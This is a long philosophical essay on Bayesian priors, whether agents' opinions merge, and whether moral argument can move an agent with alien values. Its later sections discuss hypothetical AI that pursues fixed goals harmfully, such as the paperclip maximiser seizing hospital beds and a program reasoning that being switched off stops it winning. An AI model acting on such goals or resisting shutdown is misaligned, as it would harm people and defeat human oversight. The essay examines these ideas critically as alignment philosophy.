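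Each red ball makes the first agent expect more reds and the second expect fewer, although neither has made an arithmetic mistake. Yudkowsky suggests that the second prior may be less "reasonable", but this depends on the barrel. A card player who has seen four aces leave the pack is right not to expect a fifth. But an agent that reasons this way about everything will expect an event less the more often it has happened. Hallquist's *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky imagines asking such creatures why they keep using priors that never work. They answer "Because it's never worked for us before!", since by their reasoning past failure makes future success more likely.

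Hallquist also quotes a case in which an agent learns nothing about later draws from earlier ones. The agent knows that a monkey has filled an urn with ten balls, each of which had a 1/4 probability of being red, independently of the others. The agent draws three balls without putting them back, and all three are red. The probability that the fourth is red is still 1/4, because the colours of the first three carry no information about the other seven.

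This failure to learn comes from treating the balls as independent. Yudkowsky blames it on a "maximum-entropy prior", roughly a prior that is as spread out as the known facts allow, but a prior can spread probability evenly and still allow learning. Suppose an agent has no idea how someone filled the urn and wants to treat all the possibilities equally. If it treats every number of red balls from zero to ten as equally likely, it follows Laplace's rule, and after three reds it gives the next ball a probability of 4/5 of being red. If it instead treats every possible sequence of ten colours as equally likely, each ball is red with probability 1/2 independently of the rest, so the agent stays at 1/2 whatever it draws.

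### Eighty heads

Ines and Felix watch someone toss a coin. They agree that it is either fair or biased, and that a biased coin would land heads with probability 0.8. Ines puts the probability that the coin is biased at 1 per cent, and Felix puts it at zero. The coin lands heads 80 times in 100 tosses.

Each head is 1.6 times as likely with the biased coin as with the fair one (0.8 divided by 0.5), and each tail is 0.4 times as likely. Multiplying 1.6 by itself for the 80 heads and 0.4 by itself for the 20 tails, then multiplying the results, gives a likelihood ratio of about 235 million. Ines began at odds of 1 to 99, so she ends at about 2.4 million to one in favour of the biased coin. Felix began at odds of zero, so his odds stay at zero. He has to attribute the 80 heads to chance, and he still thinks the next toss is as likely to be tails as heads.

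A very small prior is different from zero, though an observer could easily confuse them. Someone who began at one in a trillion would still give the biased coin a probability of only about 0.02 per cent after these 100 tosses, and would look much like Felix. After another 100 tosses with the same result, she would favour the biased coin by about 55,000 to one, while Felix would still give it a probability of zero.

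### Agreement in the long run

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem about when opinions merge. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, state it precisely for two agents who have different priors, see the same ever-growing stream of evidence and update by Bayes's rule. The distance between their opinions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give any one event, including events in the distant future. If the second agent gives zero probability to every event that the first does, then the second is certain, before seeing any evidence, that this distance will shrink to zero. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer later showed that opinions will not merge in this sense without this condition. According to Parmigiani's (2012) summary in *The Contributions of David Blackwell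 to Bayesian Decision Theory*, all rational "(and not too opinionated)" agents will agree if they have enough common data.

The agents are certain only according to their own probabilities. Ines rules out nothing that Felix thinks possible, so the theorem applies, and Felix is certain that she will come to share his view. Ines gives this a probability of 99 per cent, and expects lasting disagreement if the coin is biased. The coin does seem to be biased, so their opinions are moving apart. This does not contradict the theorem, which implied only that Felix would be certain of agreement, and he was wrong. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, adds that if neither agent rules out anything that the other thinks possible, both will be certain that their opinions will merge.

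This condition is more demanding than it sounds, because it covers the whole infinite sequence of evidence. Suppose the monkey never runs out of balls. One agent is certain that each ball is red with probability 1/4, independently of the others, and another is certain that the probability is 1/2. Neither rules out any finite series of draws. But the first is certain that a quarter of the balls will be red in the long run, and the second that half will, so each gives zero probability to what the other is sure of. They will always disagree about how likely the next ball is to be red. Telling agents never to assign zero probability wouldn't solve this, because there are too many infinite sequences of red and white for any prior to give each one a positive probability.

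The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement can take, and people have to argue with finite evidence. In Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, two experts are forecasting an election between two parties, each with two candidates. The first expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning, and the second gives it 7/12. They then learn who has won the primaries. The first expert had considered the first party's nominee the weakest of the four candidates, while the second had considered the same nominee the strongest. The news moves their estimates further apart, to 1/3 and 2/3, though neither expert has reasoned badly.

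Shared evidence can make people disagree about a claim they had agreed on. Suppose two art dealers consider a bet that pays out if a fair coin lands heads and a certain painting is genuine, or if the coin lands tails and the painting is fake. One dealer gives the painting a 10 per cent chance of being genuine and the other gives it 90 per cent, but both give the bet a 50 per cent chance of paying out. They then see the coin land heads. The bet now pays out only if the painting is genuine, so the first dealer gives it a 10 per cent chance and the second gives it 90 per cent. The same toss changed their views of the bet in different ways because they already disagreed about the painting.

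In 1979 psychologists showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same conflicting studies, and each side became more convinced of its view. In 1982 Lee Ross, who had worked on the experiment, and Craig Anderson wrote that this response was at odds with any sensible strategy one could imagine for using evidence. The election example shows that their conclusion was too hasty, but it does not show that the people in the experiment reasoned well.

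Nielsen and Stewart also replace Blackwell and Dubins's condition with a weaker one. Under the weaker condition, an agent must be certain that it and the other agent will either reach consensus or become completely polarised, but it may be uncertain which. For example, before the first toss, Ines assigned a probability of 99 per cent to consensus and 1 per cent to polarisation.

### Agreement without the same evidence

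The economist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people with the same prior see different evidence, and their opinions about some event are common knowledge, those opinions must be equal. Something is common knowledge between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that she knows it, and so on without end.

His own illustration uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Two people each toss it once in private. One gets heads and the other tails, so by Laplace's rule they give the next toss a 2/3 and a 1/3 chance of heads. When they share these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Agreement takes longer if each has had several tosses and doesn't know how many the other has had. Someone could say 2/3 after one head or after three heads and one tail, so the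 listener can't tell from the figure alone how much evidence is behind it. They would have to revise and announce their figures again, perhaps many times. The theorem implies that they will keep doing so until the figures match.

The proof is short:

- Let S be the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge between them.
- The first person's opinion is common knowledge, so whatever she might have learned within S, her probability for the event is the same number, q₁.
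- Her probability for the event given S is an average of these identical numbers, so it is also q₁.
- By the same reasoning, the second person's probability for the event given S is q₂.
- They share a prior, which gives the event only one probability given S. Therefore q₁ = q₂.

Only the last step needs the common prior, and without it the two numbers could be anything.

Two people can each know the other's opinion and still disagree. Aumann gives an abstract example, which can be restated with cards. Someone draws a card from four, numbered 1 to 4, and asks Maya and Tom for the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. Both know that Maya will learn whether the card is in the lower or the upper pair, and that Tom will learn only whether it is a 4. The card is a 1. Maya learns that it is a 1 or a 2 and privately puts the probability at 1/2. Tom learns that it is not a 4 and privately puts it at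 1/3. Maya can work out Tom's figure because she also knows that the card is not a 4. Tom can work out hers because she would think 1/2 with either pair.

Tom can't rule out a 3. If the card were a 3, Maya would not know his figure, because she would think the card might be a 4, in which case he would be certain. Now Tom says "one third" aloud, so everyone learns that the card is not a 4. If it were a 3, Maya's figure would then drop to zero. But she says "one half", so Tom rules out the 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

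The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. If he was right, all rational people share a prior. Aumann thought his own theorem might count as evidence against this, because people who respect each other's opinions often go on disagreeing. He did not think this evidence was conclusive, since such people may suspect each other of systematic biases. He also pointed out that exchanging opinions is a sensible way to reconcile them if they differ because of information, but not if the priors differ innately. Two machines from different designers could well have innately different priors, so they might still disagree after telling each other their probabilities and trusting what they were told.

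### The slot machine that nobody tries

Felix was stuck because of his zero prior probability, but an agent that chooses which evidence to collect can get stuck even without one. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, the model of an ideal agent that Yudkowsky thought we might not recognise as a mind. Roughly, AIXI considers every environment a computer program could simulate, gives each one a positive prior probability, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

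AIXI's prior depends on a choice of programming language, because it gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and a program that is short in one language may be long in another. This choice matters little for an agent that only makes predictions, since changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a fixed amount, but it can matter enormously for an agent that acts.

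An agent plays one of two slot machines every day. The left one pays 30 pence, and the right one would pay a pound. The agent's prior gives about 99 per cent to a world in which the left machine works normally, but anyone who touches the right one never receives anything again. Leike and Hutter call this "hell". The remaining 1 per cent or so goes to ordinary worlds. The agent plays the left machine and gets 30 pence, as it would in either kind of world, so its probabilities don't change. Trying the right machine has an expected value of about a penny a day at most. The agent will therefore play the left machine for ever, unless it comes to expect less than about a penny a day from that machine.

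They call this a dogmatic prior and prove that one exists for any behaviour that a program could carry out. While the agent keeps to that behaviour, everything it sees and hears is equally probable with or without the threat of hell. If a visitor gave it an excellent argument that the right-hand machine is safe, its probabilities for the two kinds of world would not change, because her argument was equally probable in both.

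AIXI learns to predict the results of what it does, but not necessarily the results of what it never tries. An agent in a guessing game could therefore keep to a strategy that gets a third of its answers right, even though random guessing would get half right. But an agent that cares only about its next reward would not be deterred from trying other strategies by the threat of hell. In some environments where no mistake is permanent, a sufficiently patient agent also learns to act as well as possible.

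The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it thinks worthwhile. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts for a while as though it were true. Such an agent would eventually try the right-hand machine and find the pound. But if the threat were real, the agent would lose everything. Leike and Hutter say that another exploring agent has to take actions it knows are very likely to bring extreme loss or danger.

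### Can a prior be irrational?

Felix and the slot-machine agent both follow Bayes's rule perfectly, so whether they are irrational depends on whether a prior can itself be irrational. Statisticians and philosophers have long disagreed about this, and Zaffora Blando describes both sides in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*. Objective Bayesians, such as E. T. Jaynes, hold that rationality permits only certain priors, perhaps those that respect the symmetries of a problem or match known frequencies. Subjective Bayesians, such as Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, require only coherence, which means that an agent's probabilities must obey the laws of probability, so that nobody can offer it a set of bets on which it is bound to lose. They hold that no coherent prior is better than any other.

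The best argument for the objective side comes from Harsanyi. If two agents have exactly the same information and still differ, nothing they know explains the difference, so at least one of them seems to be making something up. But it is hard to find a rule that picks out the right prior. In the urn example, symmetry gave 4/5 when the agent spread its probability evenly over the possible numbers of red balls, and 1/2 when it spread its probability evenly over the possible sequences.

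Leike and Hutter have the same difficulty with AIXI. They would like to dismiss dogmatic priors as unnatural. One test would require that programs can be translated between the agent's programming language and some standard language without becoming much longer. But a prior like the slot-machine agent's could pass this test, because translation from the standard language need add only 7 bits, and somebody would still have to choose the standard. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find a natural choice by mathematics alone, but the solution he was looking for does not exist.

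Subjective Bayesians can answer that the choice of prior hardly matters, because evidence will remove its influence. The philosopher Patrick Suppes wrote that a well-designed experiment will "render insignificant the diversity of prior opinion". This explains well why scientists with different hunches come to agree. But Blackwell and Dubins's theorem covers only priors that are already compatible, and coherence does not require an agent's prior to be compatible with anyone else's. A subjective Bayesian can therefore predict that Felix and Ines will never agree, but has no grounds for saying Felix made a mistake.

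Zaffora Blando proves a version of the theorem for agents whose priors a computer could calculate. Their opinions will merge if they agree about which endless streams of data are random, in the sense that no program could find a pattern in them. Random streams still have overall regularities, such as a stable proportion of heads in coin tosses, so she interprets the condition as agreement about how regular nature is. An agent cannot get such a substantial belief about the world from Bayes's rule.

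Sumpter (2026), in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*, tries to get past the dispute by drawing on Davidson. Sumpter argues that a system of beliefs must satisfy three constraints: coherence, charity and triangulation. Charity requires that an interpreter can read the believer as mostly right. Triangulation is the idea that what a belief is about depends on two or more agents responding to the same things in a shared world. In Sumpter's example, a football fan called Joe writes down the result of every shot his team takes. If Joe's wife found a notebook full of perfectly consistent calculations that never mentioned football, she could not tell from it what he believed about the game.

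Sumpter thinks good statisticians already choose priors in this spirit. When they ask experts for estimates, they assume other people are largely right, and when they use frequencies from similar cases, they tie their beliefs to a shared world. He regards Jaynes's rules as conventions that help analysts compare their results, not as a way to find the one correct prior.

This account does not show what is wrong with Felix, though it is plausible as an account of good practice. Sumpter says that charity and triangulation are conditions for having definite beliefs at all, and that they hold of any belief system, "well or badly run", so Felix must already satisfy them. Ines can see exactly what he believes about the coin, and he may be right about nearly everything else. As with Ruth's robot and the pharmacy, charity limits how much a believer can get wrong without ruling out a particular error.

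Sumpter also argues, more helpfully, that Bayes's theorem only relates probabilities that an agent has already fixed. Before the first toss, Felix's prior settled what he would think after 80 heads, so seeing them only told him which of his existing answers to use. In Sumpter's view, real learning happens when someone checks the whole model and replaces it. Joe's daughter Jen goes through his notes and finds that the team scored from 9.55 per cent of the shots it took directly after a goal, and from 10.05 per cent of the others. Anyone certain that the shots were independent could have updated on them for ever without finding this difference.

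Felix could do something similar if the 80 heads made him wonder whether he had considered the right possibilities. People often do this, but Bayes's rule does not require it, and a machine will do it only if its design or training lets it detect that its model is failing. The theorems about merging also do not guarantee that two agents who rebuild their models will arrive at the same one.

### Which assumptions do the work

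People meet the conditions for agreement fairly often, perhaps because they have similar senses and upbringings and live in the same world. Someone who expects evidence to persuade an artificial agent assumes that the agent meets these conditions too, but an agent can follow Bayes's rule without meeting any of them.

| Result | The assumption about the agent that does the work | A case without it |
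|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule: an agent that sees more reds expects more reds | It treats the balls it has seen as evidence about the rest | The agent with the monkey's urn stays at 1/4 |
| Blackwell and Dubins: opinions merge in the long run | It does not rule out what the other agent thinks possible | Felix stays at zero after 80 heads |
| Aumann: opinions that are common knowledge are equal | It has the same prior as the other agent | Two machines with innately different priors exchange opinions and still disagree |
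| Leike and Hutter: a bad prior can fix an agent's behaviour for ever | It explores only when it expects exploring to pay | An agent with added exploration tries the right-hand slot machine |

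## Can a moral argument move an agent that does not share our values?

Two agents with the same prior and the same evidence could agree about every fact and still act differently because they want different things. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, which wants only paperclips. Suppose it comes to a hospital to take the steel beds for wire. A nurse tells it that forty patients would suffer, and that it ought not to make people suffer for paperclips.

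For her argument to save the beds, the machine has to understand what she says, accept that it is true, and act on it. People often do all three at once. A man who hears that his cigarette is making a baby cough usually sees the point, agrees and puts it out within a few seconds. But even people can take one step without the next. An atheist can understand the claim that missing Mass is a sin, and work out which of her neighbours it applies to, without accepting it. Someone may accept that they ought to visit their aunt and still stay at home.

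### What the paperclip maximiser knows

Commenters under *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* disagreed about the claim that a machine they called Clippy knows what is moral and doesn't care.

To say that Clippy knows what is moral could mean that it can predict which actions humans will call moral, much as an atheist can predict what a priest will call a sin. A clever machine could surely learn this from how people talk. But then Clippy has only understood the nurse, without accepting that it ought to leave the beds. Its indifference therefore does not show that an agent can accept a moral claim and remain unmoved.

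One commenter compared Clippy to a creationist who knows what other people believe about the Earth and doesn't care. Such a creationist might pass a geology exam and still be wrong about the Earth's age. Similarly, a machine that can only predict our moral opinions might be missing something if there are moral facts, but not if "morality" is just a name for what humans value.

Another commenter imagined that humans had only ever spoken one language, called "the Language". If aliens arrived, philosophers would argue about whether the aliens had the Language, and the answer would depend on whether the word meant that one language or any language. "Morality" could likewise mean our values or any agent's values. If it means ours, Clippy can know what is moral and not care, but if it means any agent's, Clippy's values about paperclips are a morality too.

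The remark could also mean that Clippy knows what it ought to do. One commenter understood "moral" this way, as roughly "that which one should do". On this reading, Clippy accepts the nurse's claim but feels no inclination to leave the beds alone. Motivational internalists say this is impossible, because anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is at least slightly moved to do it, even if another desire is stronger. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested in 1952 that people who seem to be exceptions use such words in inverted commas, to mean what other people call good or right. Clippy would then know only what humans call moral. Motivational externalists, such as David Brink, reply that we can easily imagine an amoralist who believes that cruelty is wrong and asks why he should care.

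The nurse loses the beds either way, but what she should try next depends on which side is right. If the internalists are right, an argument that really convinced the machine would also move it a little, so she should look for a better argument. If the externalists are right, even a perfect argument might not change what it does.

### Reasons and existing motives

In a 1979 paper, Bernard Williams asked whether someone can have a reason to act that is unconnected to anything he wants. His example was Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen comes from a family of soldiers who insist he has a reason to join the army, but he hates everything about military life. Williams argued that Owen has a reason to enlist only if sound reasoning from his existing motives could lead him to want to.

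Williams counted loyalties and principles among these motives, so they need not be selfish. Sound thinking can also correct mistakes. Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to add tonic to petrol that he believes is gin. The man has no reason to drink it, even though he thinks he does.

Williams argued that a reason must be able to explain why somebody acts. A reason unconnected to Owen's motives could explain his enlisting only if he came to believe he had that reason and the belief moved him. If the thinking that led him to this belief started from something he cared about, the reason was connected to his motives after all. Otherwise, Williams could not see how thinking would produce the new motive. The family might frighten or charm Owen into the army, but they could not show him that he was being irrational.

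If Williams is right, the nurse may call the machine cruel, but she can't truthfully say that it has a reason to spare the patients. She can still persuade it if she can show that sparing them would help it make paperclips, for example because one of them is the only engineer who can mend its furnace.

An argument of this kind could even lead the machine to change its goal. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines that a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser calculates that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its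 goal without ever concluding that ecosystems matter more than paperclips.

By the same calculation, the machine should usually keep its current goal. Its only standard for judging another goal is the number of paperclips that would result, and a machine that cared about ecosystems would normally make fewer paperclips.

### Could morality be part of being an agent?

Christine Korsgaard replied to Williams in 1986 that his principle does not tell us which motives a rational agent could reach. If rational thought could itself lead to moral motives, every rational agent would have moral reasons, and Williams's principle would allow this. She tried to show that it could in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). In outline, she argued as follows:

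- An agent that can reflect on its impulses needs a reason to act on one rather than another.
- It finds reasons in how it thinks of itself, for example as a mother, a teacher or a friend. Korsgaard calls these practical identities.
- It could give up any one of these identities but not all of them, because it would then have no reason to do anything. It needs them because it is a reflective being that has to act, which Korsgaard calls its humanity.
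- So if it treats anything as a reason, it must value its own humanity.
- Reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so it must value humanity in others too.

This is a form of constitutivism, the view that some norms bind every agent because they are part of what it is to be an agent. If the argument works, the nurse can appeal to a commitment the machine has simply because it acts, so she doesn't need to find a motive it happens to have.

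The last step is the hardest to accept, because someone might value her own humanity as the source of her reasons and care nothing for anyone else's. Korsgaard answers that if a stranger torments you and you tell him to stop, he can't hear your words as mere noise. By understanding you, he acknowledges that you have given him a reason to stop, even if he ignores it. This is plausible for two people, but the paperclip maximiser could understand every word a patient says and treat it only as information about what the patient will do next.

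David Enoch made a more general objection in 2006. Even if Korsgaard is right about what agency requires, the machine could reply that it is a "shmagent", something very like an agent but without the aims or commitments said to constitute agency. It could still make plans and carry them out, and see no reason to become an agent. Enoch compared this to chess. Trying to checkmate the opponent may be part of playing chess, but this gives you a reason to try only if you have a reason to play.

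Constitutivists answer that nobody can opt out of agency the way they can opt out of chess. Luca Ferrero argued in 2009 that a person who asks whether she has reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which is something agents do. Deciding to stop being an agent is also something only an agent can do, so she cannot reject agency from outside it. Enoch replied in 2011 that even if this is true, it does not show that she has reason to care. If a kidnapper forces you to play chess, you may still have no reason to want to win.

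The constitutivist answer works best against a person who asks the question. The machine can take the beds without asking it. If agency means only choosing means to ends, the machine cannot opt out of agency, but this doesn't commit it to caring about patients. If agency includes valuing humanity in everyone, the machine may never have been an agent. Korsgaard might then be right about every agent, but the nurse would still need another way to protect the beds.

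### A villain who makes no mistake

Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that reasons depend on the standpoint of a being that values things, but denies that this standpoint leads to morality. Street holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's values together with the facts, and that valuing things does not in itself determine what those values are.

In a 2009 paper, Street defended this view using the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the relevant facts, makes no errors of logic, and has no other value that conflicts with this one. Many philosophers think he must still be making some mistake. Street accepts that Caligula has reason to torture people. She thinks this sounds incredible partly because we have never met anyone like him. Real tyrants usually have other attachments,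 and an argument might appeal to those.

A moral realist, who believes in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's values, can reply that a perfectly consistent view of how to treat people can still be false, just as a perfectly consistent account of the Earth's history can. This is a fair reply to Street's claim about what Caligula has reason to do, but it doesn't help anyone who has to argue with Caligula. The realist can say that Caligula is wrong but can't show it from any premise he accepts.

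Street's paper also defends a less frightening character, whom Derek Parfit invented as an example of irrationality. This man cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Whether or not his indifference is irrational, he might be excellent at planning, and might skillfully arrange to have all his dental work done on Tuesdays.

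### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. He illustrated this with Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, who could be intelligent even if he is irrational.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence, in this sense, could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom says "more or less" because there are exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

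The orthogonality thesis is easiest to defend if, as David Hume held, beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A machine could then learn every moral truth and still not act on any of them unless it also had some desire to. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs made it want. It might be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs at all, perhaps because grasping moral facts takes some further faculty. Or it might be built so differently from us that it has nothing we would call beliefs or desires.

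People who argue about the thesis often have different claims in mind.

| Version | What it claims about paperclips | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Some possible agent is highly intelligent and has paperclips as its final goal | An argument that high intelligence by itself rules out some goals |
| As easy to build | A designer who understood intelligence would find this agent no harder to build than the goal itself requires | Evidence that an agent with this goal would have to be inefficient or unstable |
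| As likely | The ways people actually make machines produce this goal as readily as any other | Evidence that training or competition favours some goals over others |

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* calls the first version weak and the second strong. It supports both with a thought experiment in which someone offers humanity extremely valuable goods in exchange for paperclips. We could work out how to make a great many while still growing the food we need. Planning for paperclips is therefore no harder than planning for anything else, and a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same planning.

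This is a convincing argument about planning. It gives less support to the second version, because we would be making paperclips for the sake of something else, and a mind that wanted only paperclips might have problems that we wouldn't. It does not support the third at all. Bostrom himself says the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a machine whatever goal we chose. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the claim that such agents are possible and then proceeding as if they had shown that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motives.

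### Would intelligent agents come to agree about morality?

Some moral realists expect that sufficiently intelligent agents would discover the moral truth and act on it. Häggström points out that this requires an objectively true morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and that learning it compels the agent to act accordingly. He calls the combination of these claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If they are all true, the nurse only has to wait until the machine is intelligent enough. But many philosophers who accept one of the claims reject another. Brink, for example, is a realist who denies that moral knowledge necessarily motivates anyone.

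Even if all these claims are true, the nurse might not like the result. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggestion that the true morality might require us to maximise pleasure. A machine that acted on that morality would turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are probably far from the best design for this, so the machine would probably convert the patients too.

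Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* asks a similar question about future humanity, and it also distinguishes reaching the right moral view from being motivated to promote what is good. It rejects the hope that people will do both because they already agree about much of morality and have made moral progress. The relevant motivation is a desire to promote the good, whatever that turns out to be. An agent with this desire would be unusually open to moral argument, because it would want to promote whatever it came to accept as good. The paperclip maximiser has no such desire, and it would adopt one only if doing so led to more paperclips.

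### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who use the orthogonality thesis to warn about AI rely on two meanings of "intelligence". The thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and here "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. But when the same people warn that machines may become superintelligent and escape our control, they mean general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them. A person brought up to count grains of sand might come to wonder why she does it, and a machine with more general intelligence than any human should be able to wonder too.

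Müller and Cannon answer the objection that instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough on its own by comparing a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program that only chooses moves is not a threat. It becomes dangerous when it can reason about things outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. But if it can do that, it is hard to see why it would not also ask whether winning at chess is worth so much.

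Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, much improved Go program. Its supporters expect it to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not to think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. This distinction seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

Häggström replies that the program can consider both thoughts, but that considering a thought is different from concluding it is true. Greater intelligence would not make the program more likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is not better when the number of wins is the same either way, and an intelligent program will see this. If "better" means something else, such as "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the program may agree that keeping the promise is better and still act as before. The same ambiguity troubled the commenters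 who discussed Clippy.

Müller and Cannon's own examples also support Häggström's position. They observe that people often reflect on a goal when they have to decide whether it matters more than a conflicting one. The general gives up a battle because she wants to win the war, and the woman who counts sand may stop because she is lonely or wants to be useful. A machine with only one final goal has no other final goal to weigh against it, however well it can reflect.

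The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser could not simply realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if it changed its goal for that reason, paperclips had never been its final goal. He admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of this sort, which people who believe in moral convergence deny. Müller and Cannon are therefore right that the thesis needs an argument once "intelligence" includes everything humans can do. But an agent that can question a goal will not necessarily give it up, and if it does, its next goal may not be moral.

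### What survives competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on LessWrong in April 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that no argument would persuade every mind, but denies that training, self-improvement and competition are likely to produce such a machine. It argues that as the machine's understanding of physics improved, it would have to keep working out what still counted as a paperclip. Rivals that wanted intelligence and power for their own sake would not have this extra work and might overtake it.

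The essay uses human history as evidence that simple goals change as intelligence grows. For example, our ancestors' urge to explore the next valley has led people to map radiation from the early universe. But the essay also notes that we are still interested in food and flirting, so the evidence is mixed.

A paperclip maximiser could also pursue intelligence as a means of making paperclips. The essay concedes this, but argues that motives also have to survive reflection and unexpected changes. This may be true, but the essay doesn't estimate what resources a machine would need to keep track of paperclips, and a machine that can rebuild physics might need very few. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* suggests a further problem. Training favours motives that lead to the behaviour it rewards, but different motives can lead to the same behaviour. Selection will therefore not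 separate a machine that loves intelligence from one that wants it for paperclips if both do the same things.

The most serious difficulty for the essay is a machine that defeats all its rivals early and then keeps its goal. The essay replies that controlling everything would still require a great deal of intelligence. But this again gives the machine a reason to use intelligence, and it could have that reason while wanting only paperclips.

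The essay names results that would count against it, such as increasingly capable models keeping the exact goals of their training as their picture of the world changed. Its claim is therefore about what machines will probably be like, which conflicts with the third version of the orthogonality thesis but not the first. It conflicts with the second only if keeping a simple goal makes a mind less efficient or less stable. The essay also gives the nurse little comfort, because the machines it predicts will win pursue more intelligence and may not care whether humans survive.

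*Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* looks for moral pressure in how an agent pursues its goal. It grants that facts alone may never determine a machine's final goal, but argues that this gives weaker support to the claim that the machine will pursue that goal amorally. A paperclip maximiser that depends on human suppliers might, for instance, have to keep its promises to them. But if it keeps those promises only to get steel, no moral argument has moved it, and it may break them once it can supply its own.

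*Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, another LessWrong post from April 2026, asks where moral progress would stop. A moral endpoint is a view that, by its own standards, cannot improve further. Facts rule out some candidates. The post suggests that if markets are the right solution to a problem, other solutions will probably not last, and mentions that China's government advised Cuba's to adopt market reforms.

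Some combinations of beliefs and values are incoherent. The Confucian philosopher Mencius thought that humans are naturally good, while Xunzi thought that they are naturally bad and need traditional rites to improve them. The post argues that it is sensible to value the rites if one thinks people are bad, or to do without them if one thinks people are good. It makes little sense to think people are good but need the rites, since it is unclear why the rites should correct them. It also makes little sense to think people are bad but reject the rites, since if nothing can make people better, it is unclear what standard they fail to meet.

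According to the post, facts and coherence probably don't rule out enough views to leave only one endpoint. A person who cares only about reducing suffering might consistently conclude that there should be no life anywhere, while another might just as consistently want a universe full of happy life. The post is therefore not an objection to the orthogonality thesis, although it suggests that reflection limits the values an agent can end up with. Häggström reports a similar idea from Stuart Armstrong, who pictured an agent's goal as moving through a space of possible goals. The orthogonality thesis implies that the goal could settle almost anywhere, and the Tall Order implies that it could settle in only one place, but the truth might lie in between. If so, moral arguments could persuade agents already heading for the same endpoint as the speaker, but might fail with all the others.

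### Who is imagining a human?

Each side accuses the other of picturing the agent as a person. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazines, whose covers showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently thought of attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, and never asked what a giant insect would find attractive. Someone who expects the wrongness of causing suffering to move any intelligent being may be making the same mistake. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), from the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, says that we expect wisdom and benevolence to come with intelligence because that is how we think of intelligent humans.

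This accusation is fair against anyone who assumes that a clever machine will be kind. Korsgaard instead argues that agency involves moral commitments, so the accusation is unfair to her even if her argument fails.

By contrast, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* says that the paperclip maximiser is "not alien enough". On this view, people who imagine it have given a godlike intelligence a petty human obsession. They have also borrowed the ordinary human picture of a mind, in which beliefs improve with learning while desires stay separate. Beliefs and desires may not be so separate in real minds, since a machine that learns new physics may have to change what it means by "paperclip".

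That is a reasonable complaint about anyone who uses the paperclip maximiser as a forecast. But an example of a possible agent doesn't need to be typical, and Bostrom allows for agents with nothing like our beliefs and desires. Müller and Cannon object that the machine's critics make it resemble a human when they need it to be dangerous and a calculator when they need it to be stubborn. However, a person can be both dangerous and stubborn. Häggström compares the paperclip maximiser to a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. The addict may understand her when she tells him that it is wrong, and may even agree, and still rob her.

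## Can agents with no common language learn to communicate?

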